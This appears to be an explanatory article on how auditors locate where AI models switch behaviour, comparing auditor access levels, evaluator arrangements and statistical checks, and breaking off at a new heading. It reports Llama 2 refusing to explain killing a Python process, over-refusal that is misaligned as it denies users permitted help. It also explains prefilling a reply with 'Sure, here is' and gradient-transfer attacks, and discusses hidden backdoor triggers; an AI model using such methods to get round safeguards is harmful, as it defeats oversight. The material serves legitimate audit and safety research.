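# What access an auditor needs to find where an AI model's behaviour changes

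## What is a behavioural boundary, and why do auditors look for it?

A behavioural boundary is a place where a small change in the input switches an AI model from one behaviour to another. *XSTest* (2023), a collection of test questions for chatbots, contains many pairs of similar questions that should fall on opposite sides of a boundary. It has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe counterparts, which change as little of the safe wording as possible. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, becomes "kill a person". Models do not always switch where they should. Al Hasan and Biswas report in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) that Llama 2, an older model from Meta, refused the Python question too, saying it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

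An auditor is anyone who examines a model to find out how it behaves, whether for the developer, a customer, a regulator or the public. Auditors usually send a fixed list of prompts and report a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The rate doesn't show which harmful requests the model answered, or how small a change to the others would get it to answer them too. Knowing the boundaries provides this information, and lets the auditor compare where the model's behaviour changes with where its developer meant it to change.

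The models in question are mostly language models, programs that continue text. The input, or prompt, may hold a user's question, a developer's instructions and the whole conversation so far. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the step repeats with that token added. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

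P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A setting called temperature controls how often the sampler picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, the model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer the same prompt on the next.

### The definition

Let p(x) be the probability that the model shows a stated behaviour on input x. Choose a threshold τ, a measure of distance d between inputs, and a radius r. A behavioural boundary is then a pair of inputs x and x′ for which

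d(x, x′) ≤ r and p(x) < τ ≤ p(x′).

The definition uses a pair of prompts because text changes in discrete steps. When two prompts differ by one word, there may be no prompt between them at which p equals τ exactly.

The definition uses a probability because a single reply is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, twenty times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the verdict on the reply changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the verdict on the full set only 92.5% of the time. Some verdicts changed even at temperature 0, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding and labelling noise.

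p(x) is the sum of P(y | x) over every reply y that shows the behaviour. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) computes a version of this sum for refusal by adding the probabilities of a fixed list of openings such as "I cannot". This method needs the model's token probabilities, which not every auditor can see, and it misses refusals that begin some other way. An auditor can instead sample n replies and estimate p as the fraction that show the behaviour. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so for a prompt with p = 0.5 it is about 0.08 with forty replies and about 0.29 with three.

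### How the choices move the boundary

Every quantity in the definition depends on something other than the model. For example, one request in Larsen's data drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full answers, so p is 0.15 if the behaviour is defined as "refuses outright" and 0.60 if it is defined as "withholds at least part of the answer". With τ at 0.5, these definitions put the prompt on opposite sides of the boundary, although the model is the same. An auditor also cannot infer a model's compliance with harmful prompts from its refusals. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of complying with harmful ones had a correlation of −0.03.

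An auditor also needs a judge to decide which replies show the behaviour. At scale, the judge is usually another language model following written rules. Under the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a warning followed by the harmful content counts as compliance, and a reply on the harmful topic without usable specifics counts as refusal, but different rules could reverse both. In the pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), swapping one judge for another on the same replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. Three judges agreed in about 98% of cases, however, on whether a reply was a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas also found closer agreement on refusal than on compliance. Their two judges' figures correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance, where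 Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other.

The gap is sometimes narrower. When Zhou and colleagues later had people label 185 replies, the two main judges matched the human labels on refusal for 182 and 183 replies, and on unsafe compliance for 178 and 177. Still, a boundary in refusal is safer to report, and a boundary in harmful compliance means little unless the auditor names the judge.

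Distance is harder to settle. "Kill a person" and "kill a Python process" are close if one counts edited words but far apart if one compares meanings, so whether the pair marks a boundary depends on the measure. The input may also include more than the wording. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking agent, a language model that can act on a customer's account, whose rules allow one increase of a card's daily cash limit in 24 hours. If the agent grants a customer's request for an increase in the morning, the same request in the same words is forbidden that afternoon. For an agent, x therefore has to include the state of the conversation and of the account.

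Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, look for prompts that a model passes about half the time. That threshold, τ = 0.5, is a natural choice for refusal but a strange one for behaviour that should almost never occur. If the auditor's limit is 1%, a prompt that produces the behaviour with probability p = 0.02 already exceeds it. But low thresholds require more trials. Wang and colleagues use forty per prompt, and at p = 0.01 forty trials show no instance of the behaviour about two times in three.

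### From software testing to the frontier of behaviours

Programmers were testing at boundaries long before language models existed. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto, 2022) traces the practice to Myers, who described boundary value analysis in 1979, and to a more formal method by White and Cohen. A program treats whole ranges of inputs alike, and programmers tend to make mistakes where one range meets the next, for instance by writing "more than 18" instead of "18 or more". Testers therefore pick inputs just on either side of the edge. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) still calls the technique fundamental, because faults cluster at the extremes of the input. Experiments have disagreed about how well it works. An early study by Hamlet and Taylor found random testing more effective, while later ones, including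 Reid's on a real software project, found the opposite.

Myers conceded that he could offer no cookbook for finding the edges. Dobslaw and colleagues try to supply one that needs no specification and no source code. For a program P and two inputs a and b, they divide the distance between the outputs by the distance between the inputs:

d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b)

The ratio resembles the slope of a curve, and a large value marks a likely boundary. One of the test programs prints a number of bytes in readable form, 2099 as "2.1 kB" and 9950001 as "10.0 MB". The unit must switch somewhere between those inputs, and the two neighbouring numbers on either side of the switch have quite different outputs even though they differ by only 1. If p replaces the program's output, the same ratio, |p(x) − p(x′)| / d(x, x′), measures how steep a behavioural boundary is.

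*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) applies the idea to neural networks, where no line of code specifies the boundary. It defines the "frontier of behaviours" as a set of pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it gets wrong. A search program, DeepJanus, starts from inputs that the system handles well and changes them a little at a time. It favours pairs whose members are close together but on opposite sides of the frontier, and which are far from pairs already found, so that the search spreads along the frontier. The measure of distance depends on the task. For handwritten digits it is the difference between pixels, and for a simulated self-driving car it is the number of edits to the curve of the road.

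They then asked whether the failures at the frontier mattered. For a well-trained car, almost all the roads at the frontier were unrealistic and broke highway-building guidelines. A poorly trained car went off the road on many that an engineer might really build. The digit results were less reassuring. Even for a classifier with 99% accuracy, people still recognised 69 of 90 misread frontier images as the original digit. Every system has a frontier, so having one is not a defect. Whether the failures matter depends on which inputs lie along it.

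With language models, the edges are extremes of meaning rather than numbers, according to *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025), and they combine in too many ways for traditional boundary value analysis to cover. Lin and colleagues handle this by taking the edges from policy. They define a boundary as a division between requests that an agent *must* treat differently. For example, a bank's agent may change an account only after the customer has given two of four personal details. A behavioural boundary, by contrast, is where the system's behaviour changes, whether or not any rule mentions it. An auditor wants to find both kinds, because a fault lies wherever the two differ. In tests with planted faults, Lin and colleagues' method caught all eight in an airline agent and four of eight in a retail agent. An earlier method, with fewer than a third as many tests, caught five and two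 respectively.

### Why nobody can map the whole boundary

For a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a few classes, the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two most probable classes tie. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this definition to language models by treating every possible reply as a class, so the boundary is the set of prompts whose two most likely replies are equally likely. Nobody can compute this boundary, because the definition requires comparing all possible replies in pairs and there are too many of them. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and handles sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, which gives about 10^169,790 possible replies.

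Liang and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They square the difference between the log-probabilities of the top two replies. This is zero exactly on the boundary and grows as one reply becomes more likely relative to the other. To find the top two, they draw K samples and use the two most probable, rather than searching all possible replies. They also prove limits on the resulting error, which an auditor can weigh against the number of samples needed.

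A behavioural boundary is easier to find than a decision boundary in Liang and colleagues' sense. Under their definition, a tie between "I can't help with that" and "I'm unable to help with that" is a decision boundary, even though the behaviour is the same on both sides. Once a judge has sorted replies into a few kinds, the number of possible replies no longer matters, and a few dozen samples are enough to estimate p(x) tolerably well.

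Sampling replies does not help an auditor cover the possible inputs. With Qwen3's vocabulary, there are more than 10^103 possible prompts of twenty tokens. Checking just one of them against every prompt that differs by a single token would mean testing about 3 million neighbours, or some 120 million queries at forty samples each. In practice, auditors search selectively and report the boundaries they find, so their reports cannot show that there are no others.

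### Sharp and gradual boundaries: a measured case

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reports refusal rates to which this definition can be applied. The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request and then received the request in a fresh conversation. The study used 300 requests on ten topics such as weapons and fraud, graded into five levels of harm, each in three wordings. The refusal rate was 0.3% at Level 3 ("borderline") and 57% at Level 4 ("likely harmful").

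Gondil does not state whether these rates pool the four models. They appear in an explanation of why prediction errors peak at Level 4, which uses Sonnet 4 as its worked example. At Level 3, 0.3% could be one refusal among a single model's 300 prompts, or three or four among the roughly 1,200 prompts for all four models.

With τ at 0.5, the average crosses the threshold between the two levels. An auditor can start looking for a behavioural boundary there, but the crossing is not yet one itself, because the levels contain different requests rather than near neighbours. The 57% average also doesn't show whether the boundary is gradual or sharp. A model could reach it by refusing each Level 4 request on 57 runs out of 100, in which case the boundary is gradual and p rises through intermediate values as requests get worse. Another model could reach the same average by always refusing 57% of the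 requests and never refusing the rest. Its boundary is sharp, and one small edit can move p from near 0 to near 1.

Gondil interprets the data as showing a sharp boundary, since at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. The design all but guarantees that result, because three replies per request can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A request that a model refuses half the time would also get three identical verdicts a quarter of the time. Between 18 and 75 requests per model did get mixed verdicts, but each reply answered a different wording, so the differences may come from the wording or from random sampling. The measured accuracy of the predictions also depends on what counts as a refusal. Counting only full refusals shifted it by 0.3 percentage points for Llama and by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models, which often decline one part of a request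 and help with another.

Repeating the same wording many times reveals more. Larsen did this, though with smaller models and combining runs at different temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B got the same verdict on all twenty runs for 68% of the prompts. When the request was for copyrighted text, the most common verdict covered only 57% of the runs on average, compared with 99% for requests about self-harm. This suggests that the boundary around copyright is gradual and that the one around self-harm may be sharp, but an auditor can't locate a sharp boundary from consistent refusals without also finding similar prompts that the model answers.

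Whether a boundary is gradual or sharp affects how an auditor should search for it. Wang and colleagues model the probability p of passing a prompt as a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)), where θ is the model's ability and β is the prompt's difficulty. Their search gives each prompt a score of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, so a prompt at p = 0.5 scores 1. Two neighbouring prompts at 0.02 and 0.98 score only 0.04 each, so the search passes over the very sharp boundary between them. Near a gradual boundary, changes in p show which way to search, but measuring them takes many samples per prompt. Near a sharp one, a few samples per prompt are enough, but the results don't show which direction the boundary is in.

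### Knowledge boundaries and hidden triggers

Researchers also write about a model's knowledge boundary, which is different from its behavioural boundary. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) defines the knowledge boundary as the division between questions a model can answer confidently and accurately and those it cannot, and searches for it by tracking how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. A model can cross this boundary with no visible change in behaviour, by inventing an answer in the same assured tone. It can also refuse a question it could answer well, as in most safety refusals. The two boundaries coincide only if the model declines exactly what it does not know. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assesses how close models come to this by measuring how well the probability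 of refusing a question follows the probability of getting it wrong.

A hidden trigger is a rare condition, such as an odd string of characters or a particular date, that switches a model to behaviour it does not otherwise show. Any trigger creates boundaries, because a prompt with the string and the same prompt without it are near neighbours with very different values of p. Liang and colleagues note that researchers have described planted triggers, or backdoors, as hidden shifts of the decision boundary. Most boundaries do not come from triggers. For example, an auditor would expect a boundary between a chemistry lesson and a recipe for explosives, and can approach it from either side by making a request slightly more or less harmful. A trigger's boundary is harder to find because the model may behave well on every prompt the auditor tries, including close neighbours of one that sets off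 the trigger.

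## What can an auditor read and change at each level of access?

An auditor who cannot find a hidden trigger by trying prompts may still be able to examine the model in other ways, if the developer allows it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access: black-box, grey-box, white-box, de facto white-box and outside-the-box.

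### Five kinds of access

Black-box access lets an auditor write inputs for the system and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which the model samples each token, or its activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output.

White-box access covers everything in the model. Besides the activations, the auditor can read the weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. The auditor can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, and fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples.

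De facto white-box access allows the same tests as white-box access but doesn't let the auditor copy the weights. The auditor sends in a program, and the developer's computers run it on the model and return the results. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor gets complete access to a mock model, develops tests on it, and then submits the tests to run on the real one.

Outside-the-box access is information about how the developer built the model and how people use it. It includes training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor can have it with or without access to the model, but needs the developer's records to learn which examples shaped the weights, and access to the model to test how it responds to a new prompt.

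Casper and colleagues also list the techniques each kind of access permits. Black-box access is enough for test sets, handwritten attacks, and automated searches that work from the model's replies. In their table, grey-box access adds only searches guided by token probabilities. White-box and de facto white-box access add searches guided by gradients, attacks on the activations, study of the model's internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning.

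An auditor who can only send queries needs to know whether they go to a model or a system. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes a model, the trained network, from a system, which adds components such as a user interface and safety filters. If a commercial chatbot blocks a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped the request first. The auditor has then found a boundary in the system's behaviour, which the developer can move by changing the filter without changing the model.

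### Where the labels break down

Fine-tuning is the clearest example of the problem with these labels. Casper and colleagues mention an OpenAI interface that let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 by uploading examples, yet their table marks fine-tuning as impossible with black-box or grey-box access. Customers could change the model's weights, which is a white-box power, and query the altered model. But like other black-box users, they could not see its weights, activations or gradients.

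An auditor who sees only token probabilities has grey-box access, and so does one who sees only activations, but they can run different tests. Casper and colleagues' definition counts activations as grey-box, but their table rules out every technique that uses them. They explain in the caption that many levels of grey-box access are possible and that the table uses token probabilities as a common example.

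*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) starts from nearly the same definitions as Casper and colleagues but divides grey-box access into darker and lighter shades. It counts gradient analysis, and comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning, as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues' table requires at least de facto white-box access for both. A "grey-box" audit could therefore have used gradients under Tlaie and Farrell's scheme, but nothing beyond token probabilities under Casper and colleagues'.

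White-box access has no fixed meaning. Hurel and colleagues include training data and development documents in it, whereas Casper and colleagues class both as "outside-the-box" access. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. When they assess security risks, they replace black-, grey- and white-box access with six types, ranging from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. Their plan for improving outside evaluation begins with agreeing on common terms and tiers.

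The labels are also an unreliable guide to what access a developer can safely grant. Weights are sensitive because they could let someone rebuild the model, but Casper and colleagues argue that sharing a small subset of them is unlikely to pose a significant risk. By contrast, they say that sharing the products of weights and activations might allow someone to work out the weights. A developer could therefore have good reason to grant a request that sounds white-box and refuse one that sounds grey-box.

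### A list of handles

An audit report can avoid these ambiguities by listing the auditor's handles, meaning everything the auditor could set or read in the system. The access model is this full list together with any limits on use, such as a cap on the number of queries or an interface that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

In the table below, "set" means to choose something for a single run, and "change" means to alter the model itself, which also affects later runs. The last column gives the usual label, if there is one.

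| Handle | Read, set or change | What it reveals about a boundary | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Set | Which inputs produce the behaviour, and where p crosses the threshold | Black-box |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Set, or sometimes only read | Whether the boundary moves when the instructions change | Black-box, though many products hide it |
| Start of the response | Set | Whether a refusal depends on the model's first few words | Black-box, where the interface allows it |
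| Chain of thought (reasoning written before the answer) | Read | What considerations appear in the text when the behaviour switches | None settled |
| Token probabilities | Read | How near a prompt is to the threshold, even if every sampled reply is the same | Grey-box |
| Activations | Read and set | Whether the model represents two neighbouring prompts differently, and whether altering that representation switches the behaviour | Grey-box or white-box |
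| Gradients | Read | Which small changes to the input would move p fastest | White-box, sometimes grey-box |
| Weights | Read and change | Which parts of the model produce the switch | White-box |
| Fine-tuning | Change | How much further training it takes to move the boundary | White-box, though some query interfaces offer it |
| Earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training) | Depends on the access to each version | When the boundary appeared or moved | None settled |
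| Training data | Read | Which examples may have produced the boundary, including any planted trigger | Outside-the-box |
| Deployment data | Read | How often real requests fall near the boundary, and on which side | Outside-the-box |

The system prompt and the start of the response need care because they affect the quantity the auditor is measuring. Since x includes the developer's instructions, an auditor who can vary only the user's words sees only the part of the boundary that applies to one set of instructions. The same request might fall on the other side when another business uses the model with different instructions.

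An auditor who can set the start of the response chooses its first few tokens, and the model samples the rest. Suppose a model opens 98% of its replies to some request with a refusal, and gives a harmful answer whenever it opens in any other way. An auditor who sends the request normally would find p = 0.02 for harmful answers, but one who also starts the reply with "Sure, here is" would find p = 1. Both figures are correct, so the report has to state which words the auditor supplied.

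Some kinds of access include others. An auditor with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can obtain token probabilities, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model. An auditor can also sometimes make up for missing access with more work. Casper and colleagues note that many black-box and grey-box attacks use large numbers of queries to estimate gradients, which white-box access would supply directly. Other attackers compute gradients on an open model, use them to write a prompt, and try that prompt on a closed model. This method produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. A description of an auditor's access should therefore also state the number of queries and any other models the auditor used.

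### What theory proves about levels of access

Computer scientists have compared levels of access mathematically for a simpler kind of system. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, study programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will survive for five years. For each individual i, the program outputs a probability q(i). A tester A then receives an individual together with an outcome, which is either what really happened or a simulated result drawn at random with probability q(i). The tester outputs 1 or 0. The program passes if, for every tester in a chosen class,

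|Pr[A = 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[A = 1 on simulated outcomes]| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. In other words, nobody using these tests can tell the program's version of events from reality.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits the survival program:

- With no access, the board sees patients' files and outcomes but none of the program's predictions.
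- With sample access, it also sees the prediction for each patient in the files.
- With oracle access, it can request a prediction for any patient, including an invented variant of a real one.
- With code access, it can read the program.

Oracle access corresponds to black-box access, except that the oracle returns a probability. An auditor of a language model would have to estimate that probability from repeated replies. Code access corresponds to white-box access. No access and sample access are more like an audit of records, in which the auditor cannot choose the inputs.

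Dwork and colleagues compare the levels by how large a program must be to pass the tests. A level of access that allows more demanding tests may require a larger program. Suppose each tester is a logic circuit with s components. At the two levels without queries, a program of size on the order of s/ε² can pass every test, however complicated reality is. For testers that make up to m queries to an oracle, the proven bound on the program's size is much larger, s · m^O(1/ε²), where O(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε².

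These are upper bounds, so a smaller program might also pass. For oracle access, however, Dwork and colleagues prove that sometimes no small program can pass, if a standard assumption about counting cliques is true. A k-clique is a group of k points in a network that are all connected to each other. The assumption is that counting the k-cliques among n points takes time that grows at least as fast as n^(αk), for some constant α > 0. They construct a case in which the tests take only about n³ steps and about n queries, but any program that passes them at ε = 1/(100k) needs roughly n^(αk) steps, so the gap widens as k rises.

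The tests stay cheap because the tester uses the program's answers to easy questions to check its answers to hard ones. To check a count of k-cliques, it asks how many (k − 1)-cliques there are among the neighbours of each point v, adds up the answers and divides by k:

number of k-cliques = (1/k) · Σᵥ (number of (k − 1)-cliques among the neighbours of v)

The sum is divided by k because it counts each k-clique once for each of its k members. In this way the tester can check a number it could not have computed in the time available. The full proof starts with the smallest cliques and works upwards. It also corrects for occasional wrong answers and turns the counts into yes-or-no outcomes.

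The advantage of oracle access depends on choosing queries to suit the case. Dwork and colleagues prove that sample access works just as well if testers must ask all their questions before they see the case and can keep only a short summary of the answers. A fixed list of prompts resembles this restricted testing, whereas a probing strategy chooses each test based on earlier results. The proof concerns whether predictions match reality, so it does not apply directly to behavioural boundaries, but it does give a reason to let auditors choose their own inputs rather than only giving them logs.

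The case for reading the code is weaker in this theory. A tester who has the code can run it, so code access is at least as powerful as oracle access. The proven bound on program size is far larger for code access, but it too is an upper bound, so it does not prove that testers can find faults by reading the code that they would miss with queries. Dwork and colleagues point out that a program can pass every efficient test and still be wrong about the true probabilities, even when the testers have its code. If the testers had unlimited computing power, a program could pass their tests only if its predictions were close to the true probabilities, even if the testers never saw a prediction. How much an auditor can detect therefore depends on computing power as well as access.

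### What outside auditors get now

Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that publicly known outside audits of the leading companies' models had involved black-box access and limited documentation. Some evaluators now get much more access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought.

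Reviewers of the same document can have very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company also supplied extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review too, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

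In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

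"Employee-like" describes a position in the company, not a list of what the team can read and change, so whether the METR team can compute gradients, for example, depends on what Anthropic's risk teams can do. The access excludes customer data, so the team can't check directly how often real requests fall near a boundary it finds. It also excludes the architecture, which would make it harder to work out which part of the model a set of activations comes from.

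Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access. NDTV describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish them. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights but gets access like an employee's. Anthropic defined these tiers itself, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information such evaluators should have.

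OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, depending on each evaluation's needs. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff.

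Assessors get different combinations of access. Under the agreement in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can query checkpoints from partway through training. They can also see relevant code, datasets and training-run results, including rewards and any available reasoning. Querying a checkpoint is still black-box access to that version of the model, but comparing versions could show when a boundary appeared.

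Goodfire will analyse models during training, according to ITPro, and METR's two assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, in which Transluce staff will examine how well the tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

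Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Apollo's terms support his view. UA.News reports that they limit access to agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI may also withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but not merely because it is unfavourable. A fixed scope is especially limiting in a search for boundaries, because a result may point to a model or behaviour that nobody thought to include. Apollo still has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

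Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms with them, but in some other fields the law sets the terms. Tlaie and Farrell cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms and gives auditors access to source code and all relevant data. They also cite the EU's rules for high-risk medical devices, under which outside assessors often review algorithms and training data.

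## When does a discovered boundary hold up whichever way it is probed?

Two auditors with different access can report different boundaries for the same model, and a reader can't tell whether either has found where the behaviour really changes. If several kinds of search find the same boundary, it is less likely to be a product of any one of them. A probing strategy is a rule that chooses the next test from earlier results, within a budget, and ends by reporting a boundary. A boundary is access-robust if all the strategies in a stated set, using different kinds of access, reproduce it and none refutes it. There seems to be no published definition of access-robust boundary discovery, so this one is new.

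### Three conditions

Let S be the set of strategies, with the handles and the budget of each. The auditor fixes S before starting, along with the behaviour, the judge and the threshold τ. A reported boundary is access-robust relative to S if it meets three conditions:

- Reproduction: for every reported pair of neighbouring prompts x and x′, fresh replies from the unmodified system again give p(x) < τ ≤ p(x′).
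- Agreement: if any two strategies in S place the boundary at b₁ and b₂, then |b₁ − b₂| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- No crossing inside: where the report declares a region clear of the behaviour, no strategy in S finds a prompt with p ≥ τ.

Here ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate, and δ is the chance of a larger difference that the auditor will accept. Chance enters because the replies are sampled and the search may involve random choices.

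Reproduction rules out flukes, which are common in a search because it keeps whatever looks extreme. Suppose an auditor tries 200 prompts, each of which the model complies with 20% of the time. The auditor takes three replies per prompt and records compliance if at least two of them comply. With τ at 0.5, none of these prompts belongs on the compliant side, but about 21 will land there by luck. Forty fresh replies to each of the 21 would almost certainly show that they were all misclassified.

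The words "unmodified system" exclude crossings that the auditor created. If a model starts to comply only after an auditor has edited its activations or fine-tuned a copy, the crossing belongs to the altered model, though it may still suggest a prompt to try on the original. A hosted model may also behave differently under the same name because the provider has rerouted requests, stored the weights at lower precision or changed the serving software, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). A crossing that fails to recur a month later may therefore have been real when the auditor found it.

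If different search strategies find the same boundary, the result doesn't depend on one way of searching. To compare two strategies, the auditor needs to use the same series of requests for both, for instance one that runs from harmless to very harmful, so that b₁ and b₂ are points on the same scale. Results from strategies that explored different topics can't be compared this way. Three strategies make three pairs, so with δ at 0.05 the chance that at least one pair differs by more than ε could be as high as 15%.

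A small change in set-up can amount to a different strategy. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) would be an example.

The experiments used Petri, a tool in which an auditing language model questions a target model to bring out bad behaviour. Giving the auditing model a codebase to work with sometimes reduced the amount of bad behaviour it brought out, and giving it transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour had no convincing benefit. The description of an automated strategy in S should therefore include the material its auditing model receives.

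The third condition, no crossing inside, is needed because several strategies could all place the switch at the same point even though one of them also found compliance far beyond it. A single compliant reply doesn't break this condition when τ is 0.5, because the auditor first has to resample the prompt and show that p reaches the threshold. But a verified crossing outweighs any number of searches that found nothing. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) applies the same logic to image classifiers, running three search methods from each image and keeping the closest crossing any of them finds, since each crossing proves that the boundary is at most that far away.

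### Controlling false discoveries

Reproduction becomes harder to judge when an automated search reports dozens of results at once. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, address this for patterns of behaviour, such as a tendency to write longer recipes in French than in English. They treat each suspected pattern as a statistical hypothesis, and count a discovery when the data reject the null hypothesis that the pattern is absent. The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false:

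FDR = E[false discoveries / max(all discoveries, 1)]

They first measured this rate for five methods that rely on a language model's judgement without any statistical test. The methods ranged from asking the target model about itself to running an investigator agent that keeps a research log. On average across five tasks with text and image models, at least 40% of each method's discoveries were false, and nearly all of the worst method's were.

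Their remedy uses e-values, which measure evidence against a null hypothesis and which an auditor can multiply together as data arrive. The auditor tests a hypothesis on a batch of new queries, obtains a p-value, and converts it:

E = κ · p^(κ − 1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1

With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The running product of these e-values is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the gambler can't expect to profit, so it would be surprising to see three batches with p-values of 0.01, which turn the dollar into 125.

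At the end, a procedure called eBH sorts the hypotheses by e-value and reports the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk). Here K is the number of hypotheses the auditor allowed for and α is the target rate. With K = 20 and α = 0.1, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 200, while four discoveries need at least 50 each.

Adding eBH to the five methods brought their false discovery rates down to around the 10% target, but also removed 36% of their true discoveries on average. Some were lost because the auditor has to choose K, the number of hypotheses to allow for, in advance. An auditor who allows for 40 hypotheses and tests ten has to meet thresholds four times as high as necessary.

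DISCO, the new method, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. In return it restricts the search. It stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a fixed ceiling, or after a fixed number of rounds. In its basic form, the program that picks the next hypothesis sees only a coarse range for each e-value and never the target's replies. Madras and colleagues prove that

FDR ≤ α · E_A + K · P_H

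where E_A is the largest expected e-value of a false hypothesis that stays below the ceiling, P_H is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches it, and K is now an upper limit on the number tested. With α at 0.05, typical settings give bounds between 0.046 and 0.11. In their experiments, DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

An auditor could treat each suspected crossing as a hypothesis and use DISCO to decide which to report. That would address reproduction but not the other two conditions. Madras and colleagues had no list of the patterns a model really has, so they checked each discovery by trying to replicate it with 100 new queries. They caution that a pattern may not extend to prompts written in another way. A low false discovery rate also gives no information about the boundaries a search missed.

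### What rewording does to a refusal

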